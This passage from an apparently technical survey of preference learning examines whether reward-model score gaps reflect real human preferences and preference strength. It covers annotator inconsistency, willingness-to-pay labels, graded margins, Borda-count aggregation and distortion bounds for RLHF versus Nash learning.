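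High agreement can also be largely due to chance when one label is much more common than the others. Four AI judges in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer's claims were supported by the source documents. But 86% of the answers were labeled "fully supported", so judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time.

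AI judges do worse when the better answer depends on who is asking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to a user's personal details predicted that user's clear preferences only 60% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 59%. Both chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did. A model trained on users' own judgements reached 73%. AI labelling guided by human annotators achieved higher agreement than labelling by either alone in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

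AI labels also change what a score gap means. Inconsistency in human choices normally sets the scale of the scores, but an AI judge that runs without randomness gives the same verdict on a pair every time. The size of a gap then depends mostly on which pairs the reward model treats as similar and on when training stops.

### When there is no settled preference

An annotator can choose an answer without having had a view about it beforehand. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to argue that researchers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

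In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no attitude for the survey to measure. Later researchers called such answers non-attitudes and attributed them to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Annotators don't have that option when their screen has no tie button.

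In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. If people were looking up a ranking they already had, both questions should have revealed the same one. In Slovic's later account, people construct their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The same annotators could therefore rank answers one way when choosing between them and another way when rating them numerically.

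Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things a label can reflect. The table gives their examples from PRISM, in which one annotator scored the same answer more than once on a 100-point scale.

| What the label reflects | Answer and its scores | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| A preference constructed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question |
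| A fault of the instrument | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| A real preference, perhaps still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | Train on it |

Asking annotators the same question again can miss differences in how they interpret it. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each can answer consistently.

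### Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

In the first of their two studies, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of similar prompts where the same annotator had scored the answers at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65, and giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. In 44 of those 65 pairs, the answers also came from the same model, and their scores differed by 15 to 90 points.

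The researchers read these cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as faults of the instrument and one as a real but unsettled preference. These classifications are interpretations. For example, the researchers put greetings under non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM annotators score competing answers side by side, so a greeting may have received a low score because a better answer appeared next to it. The 44 cases also don't show how often people are consistent, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed.

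The second study used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 17% of the comparisons, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Some differences in wording may have mattered, though. In a pair about reverse-engineering software, only one version said that the aim was to find weaknesses "without exploiting them".

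The researchers also grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings, and they called a high ratio inconsistency. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

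Both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. When all five came from the more consistent half, 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts flipped, or about 11%. When all five came from the less consistent half, 11 flipped. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts added together, which is 28 of 150.

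The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a request for help with stalking at 90 has high variance for a good reason, while one who rates everything about privacy at 80 looks very consistent. The ratio was lower among annotators who gave higher harm ratings. This could mean that permissive annotators are unreliable, as the researchers suggest, or that they distinguish more between cases.

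Neither study measures how often people change their minds when choosing between two answers. Both datasets use numerical ratings, largely of value-laden material, and PluriHarms contains no answers. Someone could score an answer 87 one day and 54 the next and still prefer it to the other answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. The 75 repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are more direct evidence that pairwise labels can be unstable, but they come from only ten people.

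### Weak preferences and artefacts

The standard approach uses random utility models, which already allow for choices to vary. If annotators pick A 75% of the time, the fitted model represents this as a weak preference, with a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, but they object that the model gives every 75% split the same score gap, whatever produced it. All the annotators might lean slightly towards A on its merits, half might firmly prefer A while the other half click at random, or nobody might have a view about the content and 75% pick A because it's longer.

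The reply works fairly well for random clicks but much less well for a bias toward longer answers. If everyone clicks at random, the fitted gap is about zero, which is correct. If only some people do, the gap shrinks but the right answer still scores higher. With length bias, more labels only increase the statistical confidence that the longer answer is better. Showing the answers in random order helps when annotators tend to pick whichever comes first, but it doesn't help with length, because an answer is equally long in either position.

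Richer models can add separate parameters for each annotator or item. But as the earlier result showed, comparisons alone can't always distinguish a default leaning from a preference. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask the same question under different conditions or make assumptions about what the leaning depends on.

A basic check of annotators' consistency is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random most of the time but not to rank annotators precisely. With 20 repeats, a consistency rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Detecting sensitivity to wording takes more work, because someone has to write alternative versions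 that ask the same thing.

### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could change people's choices without changing what those people valued. They taught participants a delivery game in which players lost a point for each move, earned one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths through the game.

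The researchers considered two main ways of judging a path. Partial return adds up the points earned along it. Regret measures how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal can look better on partial return and worse on regret. Some groups saw one of these quantities on the screen, others learned to calculate one, and others simply answered a different question. The table shows whether each group's choices fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's did.

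| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity on the screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, followed by choices in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, by a small amount | No |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers tried to make people consider where a path left the vehicle by asking which path they would prefer to start with. The question instead shifted choices significantly towards the regret model, which it was not meant to encourage.

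Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these methods as a way to make labels fit the algorithm that learns from them. In most cases, the rewards learned from the altered choices led to better play. Training people to use partial return was an exception. Their choices fitted the preference model better, but the rewards learned from them performed worse.

The experiments also show that people who know the same payoffs can label differently depending on their training or the question they are asked. It's uncertain how far this applies to chat assistants. All but the first experiment used small groups, and the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when annotators judge a single answer instead of a sequence of moves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments closer to RLHF, in which people sometimes overrode their own judgements because they believed a system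 would learn from their responses.

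## Whether a larger score gap means a stronger preference

Even if every label reflected a real preference, a wide score gap would show that people pick answer A over answer B very reliably, but not necessarily that they care much about getting A. Training with a KL penalty still uses the gap as though it measured how much they care.

### Reliability and importance

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone picks the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections the same score gap, although the second matters far more.

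The fit recovers utility divided by noise, so these two pairs can have the same score gap only if their noise differs. The table uses invented utilities to show how this could happen.

| Pair | Utility gap | Noise scale | Share picking the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error corrected | 0.2 | 0.04 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Obviously dangerous medical advice corrected | 100 | 20 | 99.3% | 5 |
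| Medical error that most annotators miss corrected | 100 | 200 | 62% | 0.5 |

In the last row, an important difference gets a small gap because few annotators can see it.

The spelling correction wins so reliably because the two answers are otherwise identical. Whatever an annotator likes or dislikes about the rest of the text that day applies to both and cancels out. If the random parts of the annotator's impressions of the two answers have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of their difference is a tenth of what it would be for two unrelated answers. Bradley-Terry assumes that the impressions vary independently, so fitting it to these lopsided results produces a large gap in utility.

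Comparisons with other answers would partly correct this. Suppose annotators prefer a third answer, written in a different style, to the clean copy 50% of the time and to the copy with the typo 51% of the time. No three scores fit both these results and the direct comparison between the two copies. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put the clean copy about 1.5 above the copy with the typo, not 5. But most answers in preference datasets appear in only one comparison, so the data rarely allow this correction.

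### Why knowing the winner isn't enough

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only which answer won each comparison can always find the assistant a developer prefers. The proof uses two assistants that differ on two prompts, with each doing better on one of them. It also uses two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that each prefers a different assistant. Because their labels are identical, any method gives both developers the same assistant, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because those would be identical too.

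These trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began.

The proof assumes that labels have no noise, which limits how far it applies to Bradley-Terry. If choices were noisy and the noise were the same on every prompt, a developer who cared more about the medical prompt would also pick the better medical answer more consistently. With enough repeated choices, the two developers' labels would differ. The theorem doesn't rule out inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies, but it shows that the inference depends on an assumption about noise that can't be derived from the ranking of the answers. The spelling example is an argument against assuming that noise is the same on every prompt.

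### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labellers for their willingness to pay, which is the most they would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's preference data. Labellers said this took about 6–10% longer than picking a winner. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the better one was more formal and informative.

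The new training method, called cardinal DPO, adjusts the policy to minimise the squared difference between its implicit score gap and the payment. With enough data, this finds the preferred assistant, provided that utility is proportional to money.

On held-out pairs, the squared error between predicted gaps and payments was 55.92% lower for cardinal DPO than for ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments had added only noise, or if Bradley-Terry had already captured the strength of preferences. But squared error also depends on the units. If the true payments for three pairs are $1, $2 and $3, predicted gaps of 3, 6 and 9 are exactly proportional to the payments but have a mean squared error of 18.7. Predicting a gap of 2 for every pair gives an error of only 0.67, even though it provides no information about relative strength.

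Whitfill and Slocum scaled the payments before training so that their spread matched that of Bradley-Terry scores, but they don't report whether they rescaled ordinary DPO's gaps before comparing errors. They also trained cardinal DPO on the same squared error they used to evaluate it, which gave it an advantage. A fairer test would be the correlation that *ResponseRank* proposes between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, because stretching either scale doesn't change it.

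Bradley-Terry uses a logistic distribution to describe the noise in each choice, and it doesn't restrict how utility gaps vary from pair to pair. Every pair in a dataset could have a true gap of exactly 1, and the model could still be correct. In a second check, Whitfill and Slocum plotted the payments across all pairs and found that the distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. They mistakenly take this as evidence against the model.

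### Payments against a count of wins

The most informative experiment used pairs of assistants that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each assistant as a whole. Labellers picked a winner and stated a payment for each prompt, then said which assistant they preferred overall. Each training method started from an equal mix of the two assistants and adjusted the weights. It succeeded if it gave more weight to the assistant labellers preferred overall.

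With three prompts, ordinary DPO favours the assistant that wins at least two. Cardinal DPO adds up the payments in favour of each assistant and favours the one with the larger total. If one assistant wins two prompts by $1 each and the other wins the third by $10, ordinary DPO favours the first assistant and cardinal DPO favours the second.

| | Comparisons | Cardinal DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
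| All cases | 401 | 90.27% | 83.29% |
| Cases where the methods disagreed | 48 | 91.67% | 33.33% |

Whitfill and Slocum count a tie as a success for both methods, and the percentages imply that 12 of the 48 disagreements were ties. In the other 36, adding up the payments gave the right answer 32 times and counting wins gave it four times. This is good evidence that the payments contain information about importance that the winners alone don't. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one because its early results looked promising, so the effect may be somewhat exaggerated. Since ordinary DPO had one label per prompt, the experiment doesn't test how well repeated choices could recover preference strength.

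The other two experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model. In one, a reward model simulated human preferences. Cardinal DPO, which used the exact score gaps as labels, achieved a 50% higher average score than ordinary DPO, which used only the winners. This shows how much perfect information about preference strength could help, but people's stated payments are much less exact.

In the experiment with real payments, the two methods ranked the preferred answer higher about equally often, 51.6% of the time for cardinal DPO and 51.1% for ordinary DPO. Weighting each pair by its payment widened the difference, to 56.7% for cardinal DPO and 52.8% for ordinary DPO. On pairs that differed mainly in style, ordinary DPO did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%. This pattern is expected if cardinal DPO concentrates on what labellers value most. But the results have no error bars and depend heavily on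 β. When Whitfill and Slocum raised β from 0.1 to 0.25, both methods ranked the preferred answer higher only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that what people say they would pay does not differ much from what they actually pay. If a labeller doubled every amount, it would not matter, because the researchers divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. A bigger problem would be labellers exaggerating some improvements more than others, for instance because paying for accurate medical advice sounds responsible. The labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time, and some of the data came from a different question, which asked for each improvement's value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Money gives the scale a unit that means the same thing on every prompt,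 but it is uncertain how accurately these five labellers used it.

### Graded labels and margins

A more common way to measure strength is to ask annotators how much better one answer is than the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for about 7,000 pairs. Annotators first rated each answer separately on helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose one of six options, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no option for a tie.

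People often disagreed on these grades. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and discarding pairs where those labels still differed widely or averaged about zero. The labels became more consistent partly because this filtering removed pairs on which people disagreed.

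The same answers had both kinds of label, which allowed a direct comparison of two ways to train a reward model. A regression model learns to predict a single answer's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4. A Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs and can use the grade m (1, 2 or 3) in two ways. A margin loss subtracts m from the score gap in favour of the answer the annotator preferred, so the model has to score a "much better" answer further ahead to reach the same loss. A scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is like including the pair m times.

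To see how these losses differ, suppose the network treats two pairs as identical, but annotators called A much better than B in one and B slightly better than A in the other. For each loss, the table shows the best-fitting score gap in A's favour and the trained models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Loss | Formula | Best gap in the example | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, starting from the regression model |
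|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(d) | 0 | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 1.0 | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 1.1 | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The regression model alone scored 93.0%, about the same as the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of approach matters little as long as the model uses information about preference strength. But RewardBench tests only the order of answers, so the results suggest that grades help a model learn which answer is better without showing that its score gaps match the strength of people's preferences. When Wang and colleagues used the three losses to train assistants with DPO, the assistants scored almost the same (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9) on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

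Meta introduced the margin loss for its Llama 2 models and dropped it for Llama 3. More recent results also suggest a small benefit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compared DPO with and without a margin on 800 prompts, using a reward model as the judge. The version with a margin won 54.8% of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters, which was clearly better than even, and 50.6% for one with 1 billion, which was not.

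Using margins also means assigning a number to each grade. Setting m to 1, 2 and 3 assumes that, for every annotator, "much better" represents three times as large a difference as "slightly better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset of more than 40,000 pairs that gives a reason to doubt this. Annotators from one company mostly gave strong verdicts on general, science and coding questions, while those from another mostly gave weak ones on multilingual questions. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the answers closer in quality. But the companies may also have trained their annotators to use the scale differently, in which case the same grade would mean different things in different parts of the data.

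### The HelpSteer3 audit

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong grades in HelpSteer3 at least predict agreement. For each pair with three or more labels, they left out one annotator's label and averaged the strength of the others, using only cases where the others all preferred the same answer. They then checked whether the left-out annotator also preferred that answer.

| Average strength given by the others | Labels set aside | Agreement |
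|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Strong grades thus predicted agreement only 3.65 percentage points better than weak ones. Even this difference probably comes from how the dataset's creators filtered the labels. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those labels differed by more than 2. The scale has no zero, so if two annotators answered +2, a third who preferred the other answer would have to answer −1 or lower. The labels would then differ by at least 3, and the filter would remove the pair. In the remaining pairs, annotators disagree about which answer is better only when two call one answer slightly better and the third calls the other slightly better.

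The audit's counts fit this explanation exactly. An agreement rate of 96.35% leaves 118 dissenting labels. If each came from a different pair and the other 2,349 pairs contributed three agreeing labels each, the total would be 7,165, the number Khorasani and colleagues report. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence of how people would agree on unfiltered data, where the link between strength and agreement could be much stronger.

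A more basic problem with graded labels is that an annotator who calls an answer "much better" may mean that the difference is important or simply that it is obvious. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a larger utility gap from a larger gap relative to noise in their audit. They prove that graded labels could separate the two if the grades had known sizes in units of utility and a prompt had suitably linked comparisons. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data had such links between different answers.

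### Response times and comparisons of differences

Asking for a grade takes effort, so researchers have also looked for signs of preference strength in data they already collect. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so *ResponseRank* sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones wider score gaps. Sorting within each annotator avoids treating a generally quick worker as someone with strong preferences. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

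Response times didn't help on MultiPref, a real dataset with four annotations per pair. Annotators there also had to grade and explain their preferences, so the time they took may have depended little on how hard the choice was. Ranking pairs by whether annotators graded their preferences "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

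Agreement was the most useful signal, but it measures reliability rather than strength of preference. Four labels give the model a better estimate of the share of people who pick each answer, which is what the Bradley-Terry gap already represents, so the spelling correction would still rank as highly as the medical one.

Another approach is to ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, treat the answer as a comparison of two score gaps. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, then r(A) − r(B) should exceed r(C) − r(D). The two pairs can answer different prompts, so annotators can show that a medical correction matters more than a spelling correction without giving any numbers. Under suitable assumptions, a complete ordering of differences determines utility except for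 the choice of zero and unit.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea by treating differences between AI-assigned scores as the true preference strengths. Choosing which preferences to compare so that each got equal coverage produced the most accurate predictions of which answer was better, about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline. But the score gaps best matched the true strengths when they chose pairs of preferences at random, which gave strong preferences more weight. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model's score gaps by how accurately it predicts the better answer.

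### When a gap reflects strength

A score gap best indicates how strong a preference is when the noise is similar across the pairs being compared and the choices aren't close to unanimous.

When annotators nearly all agree, it is hard to distinguish a large score gap from an even larger one, even if the noise is the same for every pair. A gap of 5 predicts about seven contrary choices in 1,000, and a gap of 10 predicts about one in 22,000. If annotators misclick once in 100 comparisons, those mistakes would obscure the difference. Doubling the gap is much easier to detect when the majorities are moderate. Gaps of 0.5 and 1 predict majorities of 62% and 73%, and about 300 comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to tell them apart.

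Similar noise is most plausible when the same people judge answers to similar prompts and the answers differ in similar ways, and less plausible across a whole dataset. Khorasani and colleagues trained one model with a noise scale estimated for each prompt and another with a constant scale. The first beat the second in 57.7% of direct comparisons on the 800 prompts. This suggests that the right scale varies, although the estimates may also reflect other errors in the models that produced them.

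A wide gap on a single pair can also be a mistake by the reward model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the implicit score of the assistant being trained was 5.5 higher for the correct answer.

Score gaps are most useful for comparisons within a narrow set of answers. If the same annotators compare essays on one question and split 60–40 on one pair and 75–25 on another, the larger score gap for the second pair is reasonable evidence of a stronger preference on average, as long as the annotators have broadly similar tastes. Equal gaps for a spelling correction and a medical correction are not evidence that the two matter equally.

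## What one scale represents when people disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score even when annotators want different things. Suppose half of them rank four answers A, B, D, C, from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and C, and −0.53 for D. B gets the highest score although nobody ranks it first. A and C get equal scores although everyone ranks one of them first and the other last. Everyone prefers B to D, but the fitted model predicts that they will choose D over B 26% of the time.

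Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write that fitting one reward model to many people constructs a utility function for a "mythical" user. The model's scores describe that user rather than any of the annotators.

### The rule behind the order

The scores still rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average rate of winning against the other answers in the pool. B always beats D and beats A and C half the time, so its Borda count is 2/3. A and C each have 1/2, and D has 1/3.

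Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher, under three conditions: annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly at random from the pool, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the model can give any answer any score. The theorem doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. It covers any influence on the labels that is missing from the reward model's input, which the researchers call hidden context, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, or the day of the week.

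Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Raising the score of answer y slightly changes the loss in proportion to the average, over the other answers z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)

where σ is the logistic function and P(y over z) is the share of annotators who prefer y. At the best fit this average is zero, so each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher actual rate must have a higher score. Zermelo had already found the equality between predicted and actual rates for tournaments.

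Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours compromise answers over polarising ones, and that critics have long complained that it favours bland ones.

### How the pool changes the order

Since the Borda count is an average over opponents, it depends on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, and 40% rank them B > C > A. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. Adding C to the pool puts B ahead, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. A beats each of the other two 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%.

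The ranking also depends on how often C appears. If each comparison uses two answers drawn independently from the pool, B scores higher than A once C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. In practice, a language model usually writes the answers, so which of two answers scores higher can depend on how often the model produces a third.

Language models also tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Ten paraphrases together then count as roughly one answer. But someone has to choose how to measure distance, and that choice determines which answers count as nearly the same.

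### Borda count and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled score ranks answers by their average utility across people if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. When some answers divide people more than others, the score's ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

If everyone always picks the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is the average, across people, of the percentile at which each person places it within the pool. Percentiles don't show how much more a person values one answer than another. In one of the paper's examples, a college admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content. Training therefore makes the chatbot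 show this information less, although a minority badly needs it.

One simulation used options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the population valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. An option's average utility equals its number throughout, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count. Option 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as option 0.4.

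Underweighting extreme preferences isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. Whether average utility is the right goal is a separate question.

### What choice noise adds

The noise in people's choices provides some of the missing information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B.

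If everyone reliably picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Now suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities multiplied by a number k. A larger k makes the choices less noisy.

| k | Majority picking A | Minority picking A | Everyone picking A | Fitted gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% | −0.31 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% | −0.51 |
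| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% | 0.39 |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.41 |

At k = 5, the majority prefers A so slightly that it often picks B, while the minority almost never picks A. B therefore gets the higher score, as it should if the goal is average utility. At k = 50, even a small preference leads the majority to pick A nearly every time, so the pooled result depends almost entirely on how many people prefer each answer.

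The change comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is almost a straight line near zero. When k is small, the share picking A is therefore about 1/2 plus k/4 times the average utility gap. Far from zero the curve is nearly flat, so a utility gap ten times as large hardly changes the probability of picking A.

We can't tell which case applies from the pooled share alone. A 60% share for A could come from a population that chooses reliably but in which B has the higher average utility, or from one that chooses noisily and in which everyone slightly prefers A. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises for any nonlinear link function, even with one prompt and two answers.

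### Mixing two criteria

Disagreement can also come from the instructions labelers receive. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half the labels mark the more helpful answer and the other half mark the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, without including in the combined model's input which criterion applied.

The models were tested on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one.

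| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmful answers were often more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. The combined model weighted the two criteria in proportions that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect the result to Borda count, but almost any way of mixing the two sets of labels would produce a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. Their simulation with numbered options is a better test of the theorem.

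### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues asked how much average utility a method can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same k. A method's distortion is the highest ratio, across all populations, of the best policy's average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. The best policy is chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities. A distortion of 1 means that no average utility is lost.

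With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited people. To see why, let k be 5. Suppose 4.8% of people value one particular answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all others at 0.02. The first group's strong preference and the second group's weak one cancel, so every comparison comes out at 50%. No method can find the special answer from such data, yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

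Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. This method trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. The opponent can be any other policy close enough to the starting model.

Nash learning achieves the lower limit F(k) exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Converting that win rate into utilities introduces one factor of F(k). RLHF picks the answer with the best average record against the pool, so the proof has to compare both that answer and the one with the highest average utility to the pool. Each comparison introduces a factor of F(k), which gives an upper bound of F(k)². The table gives the bounds without a KL limit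 on the policy.

| k | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning, F(k) | Upper bound for RLHF, F(k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 50 | Practically zero | 25 | 625 |

For large k, the true distortion of RLHF is at least about k, which is roughly twice that of Nash learning. Both guarantees get worse as people's choices become more reliable, because more reliable choices contain less information about how strong their preferences are.

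### The effect of the KL limit

Limiting how far the policy can move from the starting model doesn't change Nash learning's guarantee, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with k.

The construction uses three answers, X, Y and Z. Two people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. X has an average utility of about 0.1, which is 500 times that of Y. But both lose almost every comparison with Z, and Y loses slightly less often because of the two people who value it. If more than 99.99% of the answers drawn for comparison are Z, the comparisons with Z determine the scores, and Y scores higher than X. If the starting model also almost never writes Z, and the KL limit keeps it from learning to, training can only move the model toward X or Y, and it moves toward Y because Y has the higher score.

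The exponential bound requires a huge mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a later analysis by Oko and colleagues (2026) of RLHF with fitted scores capped before training. They found that if both answers in each comparison come independently from the starting model, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for Nash learning. The exponential bound therefore mainly matters when old comparisons are reused with a very different model.

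If pairs are sampled in a correlated way, so that some answers are mostly compared with particular others, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound. The link to Borda count also no longer holds, because each answer is compared with a different set of alternatives.

### What the bounds leave out

A worst-case bound doesn't predict the loss on ordinary data. In the 60/40 example with k = 50, RLHF picks A, and the best average utility is about 1.6 times what people get (0.94/0.60), while the upper bound on this ratio for RLHF is 625.

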